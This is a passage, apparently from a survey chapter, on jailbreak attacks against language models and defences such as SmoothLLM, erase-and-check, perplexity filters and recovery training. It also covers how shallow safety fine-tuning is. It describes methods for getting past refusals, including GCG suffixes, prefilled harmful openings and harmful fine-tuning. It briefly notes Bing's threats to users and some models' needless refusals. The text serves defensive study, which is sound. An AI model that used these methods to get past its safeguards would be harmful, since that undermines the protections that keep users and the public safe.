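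### Adversarial training without suffixes

Adversarial training needs new attacks at every step. An attack on an image takes a few gradient computations, but a GCG suffix can take hours. Jain and colleagues therefore used human-written prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming study instead. They fine-tuned LLaMA on ordinary instructions, and a fifth of the time they mixed in a harmful prompt paired with a stock refusal.

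The suffix attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time on the model trained without harmful prompts and 95 or 96 per cent on the models trained with them. Also training the model away from the harmful replies in the dataset made it degenerate into repeating words like "cannot". This experiment can't show whether adversarial training works against suffixes, since the training data contained none. Even the ordinary refusal training had little effect, as the models still complied with 89 to 94 per cent of harmful requests that had no suffix.

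### Random changes and a vote

GCG suffixes are brittle. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that randomly changing a tenth of a suffix's characters could cut its success rate on Vicuna and Llama 2-Chat to below 1 per cent. Their defence, published in October 2023, uses this in three steps:

1. Make $N$ copies of the message and randomly change a fixed percentage of the characters in each. The changes fall on the whole message, since the software can't tell where a suffix begins.
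2. Run the model on every copy and judge whether each reply is a jailbreak.
3. Return a reply chosen at random from the majority side.

If $a$ is the probability that one altered copy draws a harmless reply, the probability that the whole procedure returns a harmless reply is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}a^{t}(1-a)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies and $a=0.8$, this is 99.4 per cent. With $a=0.4$ it is only 37 per cent, slightly worse than with a single copy, because voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely.

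Robey and colleagues derived $a$ from the assumption that a suffix fails exactly when at least $k$ of its characters change. This is roughly true of GCG suffixes, but the resulting guarantee doesn't apply to a suffix designed to survive such changes.

Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98 per cent of requests to Vicuna and about 51 per cent to Llama 2-Chat. When SmoothLLM used more than six copies of each prompt, with randomly chosen characters replaced, both rates fell below 1 per cent. With two copies and a tenth of the characters replaced, the rates were 13.9 and 3.1 per cent. SmoothLLM was weaker against PAIR, whose prompts are ordinary sentences that remain readable with a few typos. It halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

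The GCG figures depend on matching refusal phrases, both in the vote and in the scoring. When the changes were heavy, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and phrase matching counted that reply as a jailbreak.

Robey and colleagues also attempted an adaptive attack on SmoothLLM. GCG needs gradients, which SmoothLLM doesn't provide because it changes characters at random and then takes a vote, so they attacked a differentiable substitute that blends altered tokens. The resulting suffixes were no stronger against SmoothLLM than ordinary ones. This is somewhat reassuring, but the attack may have failed only because the substitute approximated SmoothLLM poorly.

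The changes also garble honest users' messages. With 20 copies and 5 per cent of characters changed in each, accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell from 77.4 to 71.9 per cent for Vicuna and from 76.7 to 70.3 per cent for Llama 2-Chat. Robey and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this loss by answering the original message unless every altered copy produces a jailbreak, and they report that it is similarly robust. Taken literally, though, that rule would return the model's reply to the intact attack whenever the model refused even one altered copy, so it is hard to see how it could protect against a brittle suffix.

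*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) judged that changing characters in prompts had an unfavourable trade-off, and instead made changes that preserve meaning. Most such methods need another language model to paraphrase the prompts or judge the replies. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) points out that the second model adds computation and needs defending too.

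### A certificate for short suffixes

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proposed erase-and-check, a method meant to guarantee protection however the attacker finds the suffix. It uses a safety filter, a separate model that labels text as harmful or safe. The procedure checks the whole message, deletes the last token, checks again, and repeats this until it has deleted $d$ tokens. It blocks the message if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

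Take the message "Write a fake invoice lamp tin river", in which the last three words are a suffix of one token each. The filter may misjudge the full message. After three deletions, only the original request remains, and the suffix can no longer influence the result. If the filter recognises the bare request as harmful, the procedure will block the message whatever the three tokens are. Write $F(P)=1$ if the filter labels the prompt $P$ harmful, and $E(P+s)=1$ if erase-and-check blocks it with the suffix $s$ attached. Then, on average over any set $\mathcal{H}$ of harmful prompts,

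$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{H}}[E(P+s)]\;\geq\;\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{H}}[F(P)]\qquad\text{for every } s \text{ of at most } d \text{ tokens}$$

Computing the guarantee requires only measuring the filter's detection rate on harmful prompts without adversarial suffixes. Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. Llama 2, instructed to act as a classifier, detected 92 per cent of AdvBench's harmful requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they fine-tuned for the task, detected all 120 held-out requests. When the DistilBERT filter was used by itself, GCG reduced its detection rate to zero by adding twelve tokens.

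The guarantee holds only when the filter recognises the harmful request without the suffix. It doesn't cover attacks that change the request itself, such as rewording it, encoding it in Base64 or wrapping it in a story, which Kumar and colleagues leave for future work. DistilBERT's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a filter with a true miss rate of 2.5 per cent could still get 120 out of 120 right. Its training and test examples also came from the same list, and that list contains many rewordings of the same request.

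The guarantee covers only suffixes of up to $d$ tokens. A larger $d$ covers longer suffixes but raises the chance of a false alarm, because the defence checks more shortened versions of each prompt. "How do I kill a process on my laptop?" is eventually cut to "How do I kill", which may be flagged as harmful. With $d=20$, the Llama 2 version correctly passed 97 per cent of safe prompts and the DistilBERT version 98 per cent. ChatGPT wrote these prompts, and the published examples cover topics such as solar energy and Halloween. XSTest's safe questions, which were designed to sound dangerous, would be a harder test.

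Attackers can also put their tokens in the middle of the request or scatter them through it. Erase-and-check can handle both, but it has to try many more deletions. For scattered tokens, the number of deletions grows exponentially with $d$, and checking a short safe prompt for up to six scattered tokens took 28 seconds even with DistilBERT. Kumar and colleagues offer faster versions that skip some checks and give up the guarantee. One of them checked a random 30 per cent of the shortened prompts and still caught more than 90 per cent of GCG attacks, in under 0.03 seconds.

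A majority vote over the same shortened messages could certify suffixes only up to length $d/2$, because most of the versions would have to be flagged as harmful, whereas erase-and-check needs only one. It can use this rule because an attacker wants a harmful request to pass as safe, and users have no reason to want a safe request flagged as harmful.

### Whether text is harder to attack than images

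Earlier work on image classifiers gave little reason for optimism about defences against suffixes. Researchers had proposed many ways to detect altered images or clean them up, but others had broken most of these with adaptive attacks, usually by building the defence into the attacker's objective. By 2023, researchers took little interest in a defence unless it withstood an attacker who knew everything about it.

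Jain and colleagues thought this standard might be wrong for text. GCG needed five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. Images also give an attack enough freedom to meet two aims at once, but it was hard to find suffixes with GCG that both made the model comply and had low perplexity. The researchers proposed measuring a defence by how much more computation it forces attackers to use, and assuming that attackers don't have the model's weights, as with ChatGPT. They worried less about attackers who have the weights, because those attackers don't need suffixes.

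Kumar and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. They expected attacks to get past other defences without guarantees, because AutoDAN, a name shared by two 2023 attacks that produce natural-looking text, could already get past perplexity filters.

Robey and colleagues agreed with Jain's group about computation, noting that GCG runs the model about 256,000 times to find one suffix, while SmoothLLM runs it at most 20 times per message. The defender's advantage is smaller than it appears, because an attacker may be able to reuse one suffix on many requests, but SmoothLLM needs extra runs for every message. With ten copies, the nine extra runs per message total 256,000 after about 28,000 messages, a small number for a popular chatbot.

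More basically, the evidence of 2023 couldn't show whether attacks failed because text is hard to attack or because the optimisers were weak. Carlini and colleagues' puzzles had shown that search programs often miss adversarial inputs that exist, so GCG's failure to find fluent suffixes could have been due to GCG's weakness as much as to the filter's strength. Jain and colleagues acknowledged that the weakness of text optimisers "may rapidly change in the future".

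### What happened to these defences

Attacks that evaded the perplexity filter appeared within months. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) found that perplexity separated GCG suffixes from ordinary prompts perfectly, but that attacks designed to evade the filter had much lower perplexity than ordinary prompts. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which tested Google's Gemini models, a perplexity threshold worked extremely well on emails carrying unreadable attack strings and poorly on those whose attacks made sense to a human reader. The filter still takes little compute, since a model computes the necessary probabilities anyway.

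Newer detectors look at individual tokens. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* uses the probability of each token to find the suspicious part of a message. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) tracks the model's uncertainty about each successive token and flags a message if that uncertainty keeps drifting upwards, so an isolated odd word isn't enough to get a message flagged.

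In 2024 *HarmBench* showed that adversarial training could be computationally practical. It fine-tuned Zephyr 7B, an open chat model, against suffixes that GCG kept updating during training, which avoided starting each search from scratch. Training took 16 hours on eight data-centre chips. GCG then succeeded 5.9 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent on Llama 2-Chat 7B, and the model's general conversational performance held up. The gains were smaller against some other kinds of attack. Averaged over all the attacks tested, two of the Llama 2 models remained harder to break than the fine-tuned Zephyr, and the paper concluded that training might need to include several different attacks.

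Zou, Kolter, Fredrikson and others proposed circuit breakers in 2024, partly to avoid this dependence on known attacks. Their method trains the model to divert the internal activity that leads to harmful text, so that the reply becomes incoherent whatever the prompt. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues attacked a range of published defences with methods adapted to each one and got past most of them.

Companies have come to rely more on separate classifiers. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, published in 2025, check both the user's messages and the model's replies. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. A suffix that makes the model comply is no longer enough, because the harmful reply must also get past a classifier whose weights the attacker doesn't have. Jain and colleagues had expected defences to be useful in a similar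 situation.

A classifier that reads only the reply can still miss disguised harmful content, a weakness that Glukhov and colleagues had described in 2023. The successor to Constitutional Classifiers judges each reply together with the conversation that led to it. It runs a low-compute check on all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a check that needs more compute, much as Jain and colleagues had suggested doing with perplexity.

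## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Safety fine-tuning made chatbots refuse most harmful requests that people wrote, but adding a short string of gibberish to a request could make them comply. A popular explanation in 2023 was that fine-tuning changes a base model only superficially. When a developer publishes both the base and fine-tuned models, as Meta did with Llama 2 and Llama 2-Chat, researchers can test this explanation by giving both models the same text and comparing their next-token probabilities.

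### Three different claims

People who called alignment thin, shallow or superficial could mean any of three things, and they often treated evidence for one as evidence for the others.

The least controversial claim was that abilities survive fine-tuning, so a model that refuses to explain how to commit a crime could still explain it. OpenAI assumed this when it warned that GPT-4's pretrained capabilities "remain latent".

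A stronger claim was that fine-tuning changes only the style of replies, or only their first few words. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, May 2023) proposed that it changes only style, and *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, December 2023) defended the same view.

The most alarming claim was that fine-tuning leaves a model's underlying dispositions unchanged, so a polite chatbot would act like the base model if it stopped being polite.

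None of these implies the next. A model can keep its abilities after fine-tuning and still behave completely differently. A change confined to the first words of a reply can also matter a great deal if those words determine whether the rest is a refusal or a set of instructions.

### Masks and role play

The claim about dispositions spread mainly through a cartoon. Lambert traces its history in *What's With the Shoggoths?*, a lesson from his course on how developers train models after pretraining. In December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's launch, a Twitter user called TetraspaceWest drew GPT-3 as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster with many eyes from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and GPT-3 after RLHF as the same monster holding up a small smiley-face mask. In February 2023 another user labelled the monster as pretraining, a small human face as supervised fine-tuning and the smiley as RLHF. Helen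 Toner used the picture in March to explain training to a policy audience, and Lambert notes that the *New York Times* profiled it in May.

The cartoon can mean that the base model is capable of far more than the assistant shows. But some people read it as a claim that the mask hides the creature's real character, and took chatbots' odd outbursts as glimpses of it. One of many such outbursts came in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced threats to some users and declarations of love to others.

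The rival view was that the model has no identity of its own behind the mask. In September 2022 a writer called Janus had argued that a base model simulates the text it was trained on, and that none of the characters in its output is the model's identity. Scott Alexander, a blogger, combined this with the cartoon in January 2023. He wrote that RLHF penalizes the simulator for playing bad characters until it plays only the helpful assistant. In March a user of the forum LessWrong asked whether anyone had evidence of a real identity in the model, or if it "could just be a pile of masks". The writer Gwern objected that masks don't compute, so something beneath them must be playing the characters.

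*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gave the most careful version of the no-face view. It describes a dialogue agent as an improviser that maintains a distribution over characters consistent with the conversation so far, rather than committing to one. Each new exchange narrows this distribution. The paper uses the game of twenty questions as an example. A person picks an object at the start and sticks to it. A chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones, but if the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well.

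Shanahan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to jailbreaks. A jailbroken chatbot that issues threats shows that the base model can simulate nasty characters, because it learnt from text covering every sort of human behaviour. But they think it a mistake to see this as exposing an entity with its own agenda, because there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM".

The game is a good argument because it predicts something anyone can check. But it shows only that the model hadn't fixed an object, and a model could still have tendencies that recur in every conversation. Shanahan and colleagues also concede that an agent with a hidden notebook could write the object down. Their paper focuses mainly on base models, so it leaves open how far fine-tuning could concentrate the distribution on one character. They add that once an agent can send emails or use other tools, the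 difference between playing a character that acts for itself and really acting for itself starts to look "a little moot".

Lambert asks whether fine-tuning conceals a stable agent, selects one of many personas, or builds a default persona in a system that has no single self. Wolf and colleagues model fine-tuning as changing the weights of existing components in a mixture, which fits the second possibility. Nobody in 2023 had an experiment that could distinguish the three, though the claim about style was easier to test.

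### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues at Meta and three universities proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining. Alignment, on this view, only teaches it which format to use in conversation, out of the many it has already learnt. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant.

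To test this, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples, such as top Stack Exchange answers and wikiHow articles, from community websites. They wrote most of the rest themselves, in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant. Crowdworkers then compared replies from the resulting model, LIMA, with those from other systems on 300 new prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the crowdworkers preferred LIMA's reply or judged the two about equal.

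| Compared with | LIMA as good or better |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's DaVinci003, trained with RLHF | 65 |
| Google's Bard | 58 |
| Anthropic's Claude | 46 |
| GPT-4 | 43 |

These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so GPT-4 gave the better reply 57 per cent of the time. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples written by another language model. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, using sixteen times as many examples didn't improve the replies, but better answers and more varied questions did.

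None of LIMA's 1,000 fine-tuning examples contained more than one exchange, but the model could hold a conversation. In six of ten tests, however, it lost track of the conversation within three exchanges. Adding 30 example dialogues to the fine-tuning set raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2 to 76.1 per cent. Thirty dialogues are too few to teach a network to converse, so LIMA must have learnt most of this ability from the pretraining text.

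The hypothesis predicts that a few examples will be enough, but that wouldn't show that fine-tuning changes little. The number of examples measures how much information it takes to point the model towards a behaviour, and a small dataset could still cause a large change in the weights. Training on a million comparisons might also cause changes that 1,000 examples never would. LIMA is evidence about what fine-tuning needs to do to produce a decent assistant, but Meta's or OpenAI's fine-tuning may have done more.

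The evidence is thinnest on refusal. Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples showed the assistant declining all or part of a request. LIMA replied safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, a result compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. It tended to refuse when the harm was explicit and to miss it when it was implied, as when a user planned to slip something into the food of a neighbour's noisy dog. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an adversarial prompt can often get a weak reply from LIMA, and that it isn't as robust as commercial products. Meta used about 100,000 safety examples for its own chat models. A thousand examples seem to be enough to teach a model good manners, but far too few to make it refuse dependably.

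### Which tokens change

LIMA's evidence was indirect, while Lin and colleagues examined token probabilities directly. They had a tuned model write a reply, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the reply so far, and recorded how it ranked the tuned model's next token. They called a position unshifted if the base model ranked that token first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

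Lin and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 1,000 prompts and found that 77.7 per cent of tokens were unshifted and 92.2 per cent were within the base model's top three. Results were similar for Vicuna and its Llama 2 base, and for Mistral 7B and its tuned version. The shifted tokens were mostly words that set the tone or structure of a reply, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", along with words of refusal such as "cannot" and "sorry". In a reply about a dog breed, the breed's name and weight were unshifted. The differences shrank as the reply went on, and after about five tokens the tuned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five.

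Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant. The counts support this for factual answers, but they can understate the effect of tuning on refusals. A tuned model might give a forty-token reply that begins "Sorry, I cannot help with that" and goes on to explain why. If the base model would have agreed to the request, perhaps only two tokens are shifted, "Sorry" and "cannot". The base model predicts the other 38 because they continue a refusal that the tuned model has already started. The two models agree on 95 per cent of the tokens, although only the tuned model would have refused. The count measures how many tokens tuning changes, but changing a single word can be enough to determine whether the model refuses.

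The design also lacks a baseline, because Lin and colleagues compared each tuned model only with its own base model. Two language models trained separately would agree on many tokens too, since much of any English sentence is predictable. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the 77.7 per cent is due to shared pretraining and how much to the predictability of English.

### An assistant made by prompting

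Lin and colleagues' second experiment avoids both problems by having the base model write the whole reply. Their method, URIAL, uses no training, only a prompt of about 1,000 tokens containing a system message and three example exchanges. In one example, a user asks how best to hurt a friend who stole some money. The sample reply expresses sympathy, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests alternatives.

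GPT-4 scored the replies to 800 ordinary instructions, and ChatGPT scored the safety of the replies to 200 harmful instructions, both on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Helpfulness | Safety | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base, plain template | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama 2 7B, base, three examples | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama 2 7B, base, eight examples | 4.08 | 4.97 | 4.37 |
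| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 4.10 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B, base, three examples | 4.57 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 4.36 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B, base, three examples | 4.72 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 4.50 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

The better the base model, the smaller the advantage of fine-tuning over prompting, and for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B prompting does slightly better. This is good evidence that a base model already has the abilities it needs to behave like an assistant, including recognising a harmful request and politely declining it. It doesn't establish whether fine-tuning produces this behaviour in the same way as a prompt. The 200 harmful instructions also resemble the developers' own tests, so the near-perfect safety scores are little evidence of how well prompted or fine-tuned refusals would withstand an attack.

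Lin and colleagues think coding, mathematics and work as an agent may still need tuning rather than prompting alone, and the open models they tested were weakest on coding and mathematics. They also give evidence that abilities don't always survive fine-tuning. In earlier work that they cite, fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on one set of instructions cut its score on a broad test of knowledge from 42.5 to 30.3 per cent. Another set cut its score on a reasoning test from 36.9 to 2.8 per cent. Mistral's base model correctly answered that Facebook had changed its company name to Meta, but the fine-tuned version answered that it hadn't. Careless fine-tuning can therefore destroy abilities or make them hard to reach, although refusal training doesn't aim to do this.

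Later work casts more doubt on the idea that fine-tuning adds no abilities. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between a base model and its chat version lies in a small set of stylistic tokens, but argues that the abilities of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, may be less superficial. It also cites a study of which prompt cues are enough to align a base model, in which gaps in reasoning appeared just where the stylistic patterns ended. That fits Lin and colleagues' caution about mathematics. The 2023 hypothesis looks right for the tone of ordinary answers but doubtful for skills that developers now train for directly. Refusal is different because it depends on whether the model uses an ability it has.

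### Measuring the depth of refusal

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues call a model's safety alignment shallow if it changes the base model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of the reply, just enough to produce a basic refusal.

Their measure is per-token KL divergence. Take a harmful request $x$ and a harmful answer $y$. At position $k$, give both models the request and the first $k-1$ tokens of the answer, and compare their probabilities for the next token:

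$$D_k=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{v}\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}\right]$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Suppose that at the first position the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6, "I" 0.1 and all other tokens combined 0.3, while the tuned model gives them 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. If we treat all the other tokens as one, the divergence is 2.16. Suppose that at the tenth position there are three possible tokens, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 while the tuned model gives them 0.68, 0.2 and 0.12. The divergence there is 0.002.

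Lin and colleagues compared the two models on replies that the tuned model generated. Qi and colleagues instead used harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions, which they got from a copy of GPT-3.5 whose safeguards they had removed. Using harmful answers let them test whether the tuned model still resists after a reply has turned harmful.

Safety fine-tuning mostly changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens of a reply. For both Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B, the divergence between the chat and base versions was much higher over those tokens than later. RLHF's KL penalty allows this pattern, and Qi and colleagues explain why training tends to produce it. People who write demonstrations don't begin with bomb-making advice and then refuse, so supervised fine-tuning contains no examples of changing course. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the model's own replies.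 Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never generates a harmful opening, so it gets almost no training on what to do after one.

The effect on a harmful answer is easy to see if one splits its probability in two:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi(y_1\mid x)\;\pi(y_{>1}\mid x,y_1)$$

Suppose the base model begins the answer with probability 0.5 and then completes it with probability 0.8, so it gives the whole answer with probability 0.4. Training that cuts the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged makes the whole answer 500 times less likely. The model will look safe in almost any ordinary test. But an attacker who can raise the first probability back to 0.5 restores the 0.4, and the GCG objective of Zou and colleagues is designed to raise that first probability.

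### A refusal opening on a base model

Qi and colleagues then tested whether a refusal opening alone is enough to prevent harmful replies. Llama 2-Chat 7B began 96.1 per cent of its replies to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers put similar openings at the start of the *base* models' replies and let the models continue. The table shows the percentage of replies that GPT-4, acting as judge, gave its highest harmfulness rating.

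| Opening written for the model | Llama 2 7B, base | Gemma 7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The chat versions gave no harmful replies with any of these refusal prefixes, so a prefix makes a base model nearly as safe as a chat model. It works because, in pretraining text, an apology for not helping is rarely followed by help. Wei and colleagues had used the reverse pattern, that agreement is rarely followed by refusal, when they asked chatbots to open with a cheerful agreement.

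In the opposite experiment, Qi and colleagues started Llama 2-Chat's reply with the opening tokens of a harmful answer. The model went on to write something harmful 42.1 per cent of the time after five tokens and 57.0 per cent after 40. The rate hardly rose after the first ten tokens, so most of the protection must be at the very beginning of the reply. But the rate never reached 100 per cent, and the judge counted only the worst replies as harmful, so the experiment doesn't show that the later part of the reply has no protection.

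Lin and colleagues had found that the two models' predictions also converge during ordinary, harmless replies. Part of the decline might then be a general feature of text, since a longer context leaves less room for any two models' predictions to differ. The best answer to this concern is the model Qi and colleagues trained as an attempted remedy, whose divergence stays high much further into a harmful answer. So the decline isn't inevitable, and it reflects how Meta and Google trained their models.

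### Training a model to change course

The remedy uses what Qi and colleagues call safety recovery examples, which consist of a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. The text is incoherent, and no annotator would write it. The harmful part is empty half of the time and otherwise has up to 100 tokens. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on 256 such examples, mixed with ordinary instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers to keep it from changing in other ways. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

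| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reply starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Reply starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| GCG suffix, the 330 instructions | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Many random replies with varied sampling, the 330 instructions | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The model lost little of its usefulness. Its win rate on AlpacaEval against an older OpenAI model went from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent.

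Qi and colleagues changed the training and then tested the attacks, which gives much better evidence about the cause of the vulnerability than a correlation would. Deeper training almost completely blocked attacks that write the model's first words for it, but suffixes still succeeded nearly one time in five. This suggests that suffixes do more than get the model past its opening words, since otherwise the two kinds of attack should have declined together. The result fits the finding in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* that GCG suffixes have an additional effect even when the attacker has already supplied the first words.

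More safety training of any sort might explain a little of the improvement, since the comparison model had no extra training and half of the recovery examples were ordinary refusals. The remaining 19 per cent also does not measure what an attacker who knew about the recovery training could achieve. Qi and colleagues say that their methods may be vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

A second experiment also supports the view that refusals depend mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. Fine-tuning a chat model on harmful examples normally removes its refusals, but Qi and colleagues largely prevented this by penalising changes to the first five tokens more heavily than changes to later ones. With the penalty, fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat complied with 4.6 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 88.9 per cent without it.

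### Signals deeper in the reply

Qi and colleagues trained the model to recover from at most 100 harmful tokens. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested harmful openings of up to 2,500 tokens, taken from a GPT model that they had deliberately misaligned. Ordinary chat models nearly stopped refusing. On AdvBench, 25 tokens were enough to cut the refusal rate from almost 100 per cent to below 10, even for OpenAI's open models of 2025. Models with recovery training refused more often, but their refusal rates still fell as the openings grew longer. After 500 tokens, Google's Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3 per cent of requests in any of four harmful sets, while a version with recovery training refused between 47 and 61 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens. The test counts only refusals that contain a stock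 phrase and appear within the next 50 tokens, so it misses models that steer away later or in other words.

Zhang and colleagues then examined the internal activity of the open models partway through an answer. They inserted the marker tokens that the chat template normally puts before an assistant's reply, and trained a linear classifier on the activity at those tokens. It distinguished harmful from harmless answers with more than 99.5 per cent accuracy in models from several developers. The same kind of classifier did consistently worse on the activity at the last ordinary token of the reply. The separation improved as the answer got longer.

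When Zhang and colleagues inserted the markers partway through a harmful answer, well-aligned models often stopped and refused. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95 per cent of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. The effect was smaller in models with weaker safety training.

Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that safety alignment is present at every depth and only needs unlocking, but their two results support different conclusions. The classifier shows that the network represents harmful text differently from harmless text, which pretraining alone might teach it. This representation evidently doesn't depend on strong refusal behaviour, since the classifier worked almost perfectly on a DeepSeek model that rarely refused. The refusals after the inserted markers are better evidence about fine-tuning, because they track how well a developer trained the model. They suggest that refusal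 training ties refusing to the start of the assistant's turn. In the middle of a reply, the information that would justify a refusal is available but has little influence on the next token. This is still shallow alignment in Qi and colleagues' sense, but it implies that deeper alignment wouldn't require teaching the model anything new about harm.

Another response is to accept that a reply's opening determines the rest and to put a better decision there. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two open models to begin every reply by assessing what the user wants and stating a label, comply or refuse, before answering. In one version, the training reward depended on whether the final label matched what was already known about the conversation, harmful or harmless, so no judge had to read the reply. They targeted attacks spread over several messages that each look innocent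 alone. Averaged over five test sets, the share of safe replies rose from 59.9 to 90.4 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1 to 93.4 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. Against attacks written by people, Llama's share was only 58.5 per cent. Needless refusals on XSTest doubled for Llama, to 20.4 per cent, and more than tripled for Qwen.

Ma and colleagues also measured the per-token KL divergence between the models before and after this training, giving both the same instructions. The differences were spread over the assessment, peaked near the label and faded once the reply itself began. When they removed the label from the format but kept the assessment, the model was less safe against human-written attacks than the undefended model. Overwriting the label by hand could make the reply safer or less safe. The label is therefore a useful place for a defence but also an obvious target,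 since an attacker might search for a suffix that makes "comply" more likely. Ma and colleagues tested only fixed attack scripts and left attackers who adapt to the defence as an open problem.

### Whether suffixes are evidence of shallowness

Qi and colleagues argue that if fine-tuning changes only the opening of a model's responses, the model is vulnerable to anything that alters that opening. Many people in 2023 reasoned in the opposite direction, concluding that refusals must be superficial since a few odd tokens can switch them off.

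A successful adversarial attack on a model's refusals tells us very little about how deeply fine-tuning changed the model, because fragility under search is common to neural networks. An image classifier trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs has no underlying base model for an attack to expose, yet a slight change to the pixels still defeats it. Carlini and colleagues found the same fragility in text when they used brute-force search to show that a few tokens could override next-word habits GPT-2 had learnt in pretraining. If search defeated 95 per cent of shallow behaviours and 90 per cent of deep ones, a successful attack would raise the odds that a behaviour was shallow by a factor of only 1.06.

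Zou and colleagues optimised their suffixes only to produce an agreeable opening, and the model usually went on to give the rest of the harmful answer. This suggests that refusal depended on the opening. But Qi and colleagues' base models also depended on their openings, and starting their responses with a few words of apology turned them from mostly harmful to mostly harmless. Any model that continues its own text will be steered by how the text begins, so the suffix attacks alone don't show that fine-tuning is shallow. To show that, one has to compare the base and fine-tuned models further into the response, as Qi and colleagues did with per-token KL divergence, or extend the training's effect further into the response and see whether the attacks weaken.

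Resistance to attack doesn't show that fine-tuning changed a model deeply, either. A perplexity filter stops most GCG suffixes without changing the model's weights, and Ma and colleagues made their models much harder to manipulate by training a decision made at the very start of the reply.

Adversarial suffixes are even weaker evidence that a chat model keeps the base model's tendencies. GCG could often make Llama 2-Chat print an exact text chosen by the attacker, so the output reflects the attacker's choice more than what the model would do if left alone. Observing the model's unprompted behavior over long tasks, with nobody attacking it, would provide better evidence.

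## Intervening on weights and internal activations

Comparing the outputs of a base model and its chat version shows where they differ, but not what inside the network causes the difference or how easily it can be removed. To study these questions, researchers train the network a little more, delete or rescale some of its weights, or alter its activations while it runs. Ordinary chatbot users can't do any of these things, so the results are better evidence of what safety fine-tuning does to a model than of what such users could achieve.

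### Losing refusals through further training

In October 2023, three groups each trained finished chat models a little further on harmful examples and measured how often the models still refused.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used Llama 2-Chat 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had begun to let customers fine-tune without giving them the weights. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and the table gives the percentage of replies rated 5. The starting figures vary because the tests used different system messages.

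| Model | Extra training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8 | 88.8 |
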